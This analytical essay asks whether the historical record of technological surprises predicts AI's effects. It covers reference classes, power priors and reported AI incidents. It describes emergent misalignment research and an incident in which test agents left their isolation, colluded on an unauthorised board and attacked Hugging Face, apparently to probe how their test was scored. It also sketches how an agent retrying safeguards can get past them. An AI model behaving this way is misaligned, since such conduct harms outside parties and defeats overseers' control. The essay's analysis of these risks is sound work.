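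Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but do not claim that its effects are predictable. In September 2025 they added a guide to their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, with examples of failed foresight. "AI psychosis", in which a flattering chatbot seems to feed a user's delusions, surprised most observers, although they acknowledge that people had discussed chatbots and mental health in general terms. The election manipulation that many people had thought imminent had not happened. They also cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of what AI would be like in 2026, which was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. Wise found the same pattern in much older forecasts.

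Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can predict such effects, so they recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit damage whatever its source. They would fund defences, require reports of failures and protect whistleblowers.

Critics of *AI as Normal Technology* mostly deny that AI resembles electricity closely enough for the historical record to carry over. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) calls AI "far more unknowable". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, including slow adoption and the low priority it gives to speculative risks. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the essay's argument about jobs but thinks AI's dangers are abnormal, because they emerge without even the developers knowing.

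Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Early internet worms also surprised people and did billions of dollars of damage, and fifteen-year-olds brought down major websites. Software companies responded with better testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. The American government did try to restrict encryption because it feared criminals would use it, but encryption later made online shopping and banking possible.

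These are good examples of recovery, but Kapoor and Narayanan chose them to make a point, and they concede that the transitions were painful.

### Six features compared

How much of the record carries over depends on what AI agents share with the technologies in it.

| Feature of AI agents | Nearest earlier case | Which way it pushes |
|---|---|---|
| They choose their own steps | Insects and toads that people released to control pests | Towards more harmful surprises |
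| Many copies share one flaw | A faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 | Towards larger harms |
| They spread fast | Internet worms | Towards larger harms before anyone reacts |
| Developers can patch or withdraw them | Prescription drugs | Towards shorter harms |
| They may help to find remedies | Programs that search software for flaws | Towards smaller harms |
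| Most need no approval test | Thalidomide in West Germany | Towards more harmful surprises |

An insect that biologists release also acts without instructions, but its body limits its diet, so host-range tests can predict much of what it will eat. A general-purpose agent has no comparable limit, and it can look for another route when something blocks the first. But developers can run the same agent thousands of times and read a record of what it did, an advantage biologists don't have.

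Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits arrive slowly because organisations have to change before they can use AI well. In their reply to Thompson, they point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for those changes. The same is true of an agent that goes wrong by itself. Slow adoption may therefore delay AI's benefits more than its worst harms, which makes it less reassuring than their essay suggests.

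Withdrawal works only for models that a company runs on its own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can keep a copy, and the model becomes nearly as hard to recall as an insect species that has established itself in a new region. Kapoor and Narayanan think that openly available models are only months behind the best private ones.

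AI can help repair some of the damage it makes possible. Google has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software, and they find flaws more effectively than the older methods. A system's owners can search it for flaws before an attacker does, but many schools, hospitals and small public agencies have nobody to fix them.

It is risky to apply the record of drugs to AI, because most AI products don't have to pass an approval test. About a third of the surprises from GLP-1 drugs were harmful, but those drugs had already passed years of trials. The Knight essay describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. An independent trial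 before sale would probably have exposed this mistake. Some AI products, including medical devices in the United States, do face such checks.

Only the first and last features in the table directly affect what share of surprises will be harmful, and both increase it. The others mainly affect how large a harm becomes and how long it lasts.

### Tools, organisms, organisations or software

Alexander showed that the choice of reference class can determine the answer. Someone could argue that the base rate is about 0%, because humanity has made a hundred major inventions since it began farming and none has killed everyone. Someone else could argue that it is about 100%, because a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times. He calls this "reference class tennis", a phrase from the forum LessWrong. The second claim is weaker, since fossils from Kenya suggest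 that *Homo erectus* lived alongside the older *Homo habilis* for almost half a million years.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected figures for several classes to estimate the danger from AI that surpasses human abilities. The last column gives his weighted averages.

| Class | Why AI agents might belong | Why they might not | Freitas-Groff's average |
|---|---|---|---|
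| Tools | People design and sell them | A tool doesn't plan | 3.9% chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction |
| Organisms | They act without instructions and can spread | Nobody can edit an insect after releasing it | 6.7% of species die out because of a newly intelligent one |
| Organisations | They pursue goals and can outperform any individual | They consist of people, whom courts can punish | They control 20% of resources |
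| Earlier software | It runs on the same computers and has similar faults | Most of it follows rules that a programmer wrote | 0.07% chance that a current AI system kills everyone |

Because humanity has never gone extinct, the figure for tools depends only on the prior and on how many past inventions are counted as threatening. Freitas-Groff used a standard prior under which the chance of extinction, after *n* threatening inventions that caused none, is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1). That gives about 0.6% for 81 such inventions and about 6% for seven, which is roughly the range he reports. The figure for software is extrapolated from much smaller accidents, and he calls it tenuous.

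Freitas-Groff thinks the exercise is still useful because it shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. His overall estimates for extinction by 2070 run from one in 10,000 to one in six. People who think mainly of what humans did to other animals end up near the top of that range. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an earlier piece in their newsletter, that extinction by AI is so unlike any past event that people can learn from history but can't derive a probability from it.

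They are probably right about extinction, but each class still leads us to expect a different kind of surprise. The record of earlier software suggests frequent faults that companies mostly repair, while that of organisms suggests rarer damage that nobody can undo. The record of organisations suggests harm from success rather than malfunction, since the companies that sold leaded petrol were doing what they meant to do. An agent that runs on a company's servers under close watch is most like software. It becomes more like an organism as its owner supervises it less and as copies spread beyond the developer's control.

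### How to discount a weakly relevant record

Someone who thinks past technologies are only partly relevant can give them partial weight. Suppose a fair sample of past technologies contains 30 harmful and 10 beneficial surprises (both numbers are invented). Before looking at the sample, we treat every possible harmful share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If each past case counts as a fraction *w* of a real AI case, the estimate is:

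Harmful share = (1 + 30*w*) ÷ (2 + 40*w*)

| Weight on the past | Estimated harmful share | 95% range | Chance that most AI surprises are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (*w* = 1) | 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.86 | 99.9% |
| One-tenth (*w* = 0.1) | 0.67 | 0.28 to 0.95 | 81% |
| Zero (*w* = 0) | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 | 50% |

Cutting the weight by nine-tenths barely changes the estimate but makes the range more than twice as wide. Someone who says "history suggests about two-thirds" could therefore be nearly certain that most surprises will be harmful, or could be doing little more than guessing.

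Medical statisticians use the same technique, called a power prior, to borrow results from older trials, and they can often check how similar the old patients were to the new ones. For AI, the weight has to come from a judgement about features like those in the table above, and reasonable people could choose anything from nearly zero to perhaps a half.

Giving the historical cases less weight doesn't correct a biased sample. If the 40 cases came from a list of famous disasters, they would be just as lopsided at a tenth of their weight. The figure of 0.50 at zero weight comes entirely from the starting assumption, so it isn't a finding about AI. Someone persuaded by Merton's point that eager people stop looking before they have found all the drawbacks should start above 0.50.

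Some lessons from the past also deserve more weight than others. How CFCs destroy ozone is irrelevant to AI. How companies and officials came to ignore William Clark's warning about lead dust is much more relevant, because companies and officials will also decide what to do about warnings over AI.

If we give the historical record little weight, a short record of AI's own surprises would soon matter more. Suppose we observe ten AI surprises, four harmful and six beneficial (these numbers are also invented), and give them full weight. If the historical record gets one-tenth weight, the estimated share of surprises that are harmful drops from 0.67 to 0.50. If it gets full weight, the estimate drops only from 0.74 to 0.67.

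### Harmful surprises from AI so far

Nobody has a representative sample of AI's unanticipated effects yet. The AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so, as the Knight essay notes, it has the same biases as news coverage. The cases below are therefore examples and can't be used to estimate the counts in the formula.

The clearest harmful surprise came from a laboratory. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a chatbot to misbehave in one narrow way when programming also made it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. It gave disturbing answers to a selected set of ordinary questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. This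 is unusually good evidence that experts had not foreseen the effect, because they gave their ratings before they knew the results.

The surprise also did little harm, since the researchers found the problem in an experiment rather than among customers. Later that year a team at OpenAI reported that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to reverse the effect. That supports the view that developers can patch AI, at least when they know what to look for.

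The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did affect outsiders. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the company's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

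Researchers had foreseen this kind of behaviour in general terms. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues warned that a system might find a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The Knight essay mentions a boat-racing program that circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. But apparently nobody had predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves on a message board and attack another company. If a prediction only has to match the event loosely, the attack was closer to a risk OpenAI had accepted than to a surprise.

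The attack also counts against two claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide. The first is that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not while they develop it, but this attack harmed another company during a test. The second is that controlling AI without relying on its good behaviour "doesn't even seem particularly hard", but OpenAI, one of the world's best-funded developers, failed to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI engineered the AI's isolation badly and that other companies can avoid this mistake.

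In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 14%). Unlike nearly everything else in AI's record, this figure has a denominator. But it covers only actions that nobody had authorised, and there is no matching count of unexpectedly useful ones, so it can't be used to calculate what share of unexpected actions were harmful. Nor does it measure the rate in ordinary use, because evaluators choose tasks that might reveal problems. The institute had also anticipated that unsanctioned actions might occur, since it was counting them.

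### Beneficial surprises from AI so far

Programming may be the most valuable unplanned ability of language models. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it released in 2020, to predict text of all kinds. Its researchers then noticed that the model could write simple programs, although they had not specifically trained it to do so. They built a product on that discovery, and writing software has since become one of AI's main commercial uses. The benefit has been large, but agents also need programming skill to break into computers, and that skill contributed to the July attack.

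AI's progress in mathematics was surprising mainly because it came sooner than expected. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition problems by the middle of 2022. Their central forecast was that AI would solve about 13% of the problems, and the best system solved 50%. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. A computer has checked the proofs in many of them. The others include some very ambitious claims, and OpenAI warns that they could contain errors. Even if most of the results are correct, they are an intended benefit that arrived early, because developers have been trying for years to make AI good at mathematics.

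The main claim in biology is disputed. In September 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, much of the credit belongs to people who were already working on the problem, and we can learn little from the case about what AI finds unexpectedly. As with the jellyfish protein, we would need to know who was looking for what before calling the discovery serendipitous.

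All these benefits come from research and software, where people can check a result and discard it if it is wrong. As with lucky discoveries, this hides failures, because nobody counts the promising ideas from AI that wasted a laboratory's time.

### Are these normal accidents?

Charles Perrow argued that unforeseen interactions make some accidents, which he called normal accidents, inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. Several researchers have applied his theory to AI. In *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018), Matthijs Maas argued that AI systems in everyday use have these properties. Federico Bianchi, Amanda Cercas Curry and Dirk Hovy went further in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023). They thought that AI was already complex enough and would become more tightly coupled as algorithms dealt directly with one another, so a normal accident would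 eventually happen. Their forecast is hard to disprove because it has no date.

In their 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguished agents that fail to coordinate from agents that come into conflict and agents that collude. They warned that tests of a single agent may not reveal how a group will behave.

The Hugging Face attack bears out that warning and fits half of Perrow's theory. The agents were supposed to work separately, and the danger grew when they communicated, the kind of hidden interaction Perrow described. But they were not tightly coupled in his sense, because the attack lasted up to three days and people had time to stop it if they had been watching. OpenAI identified its own agents only on 20 July. Andrew Hopkins, who blamed Three Mile Island on management, could blame management here too.

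The Flash Crash of May 2010 is a better example of tight coupling. American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp fall and give people time to think. Developers could build similar pauses into AI agents, though this would slow them somewhat.

Perrow's theory also assumes that faults coincide by chance, which may not be true of agents. Suppose a system has three safeguards, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing on any occasion. All three will fail together one time in a million. Now suppose an agent can try the safeguards 100 times each, one after another. It has a 63% chance of getting past each one and a 25% chance of getting past all three. These numbers are invented, and repeated attempts are rarely independent in practice, but safeguards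 that work well against random faults may work poorly against a system that searches for gaps. The search also leaves a trail of failed attempts, so close monitoring should catch an agent more often than it would catch a random fault.

Emergent misalignment looks more like one of John Downer's epistemic accidents, because developers had reasonably but wrongly believed that narrow training would have narrow effects. Aircraft designs changed slowly enough for lessons from old crashes to stay useful, but AI companies replace their leading models every few months, so some of what they learn from one model's failures may not apply to the next.
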